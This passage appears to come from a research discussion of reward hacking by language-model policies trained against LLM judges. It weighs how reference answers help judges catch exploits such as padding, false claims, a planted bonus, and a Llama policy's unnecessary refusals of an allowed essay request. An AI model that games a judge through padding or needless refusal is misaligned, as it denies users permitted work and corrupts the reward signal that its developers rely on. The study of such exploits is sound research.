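A reference would probably expose some exploits better than others. A judge that could see a normal 350-word essay on good habits would have strong evidence that the request was allowed and that refusing it was wrong. A reference might also make padding easier to notice. It would probably help less with false claims on points it doesn't mention, and it wouldn't help with Wang and colleagues' planted bonus, which the policy earned regardless of the rubric judge's score.

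Developers can also give the reference to the gold judge instead of the training judge, as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with models that answer questions about images. The gold judge must count an unnecessary refusal as exploitation if the reference answers normally. The Llama policy's exploit fits this rule almost exactly. But the gold judge always had the reference, so we can't tell from the study how many refusals it would have missed without it.
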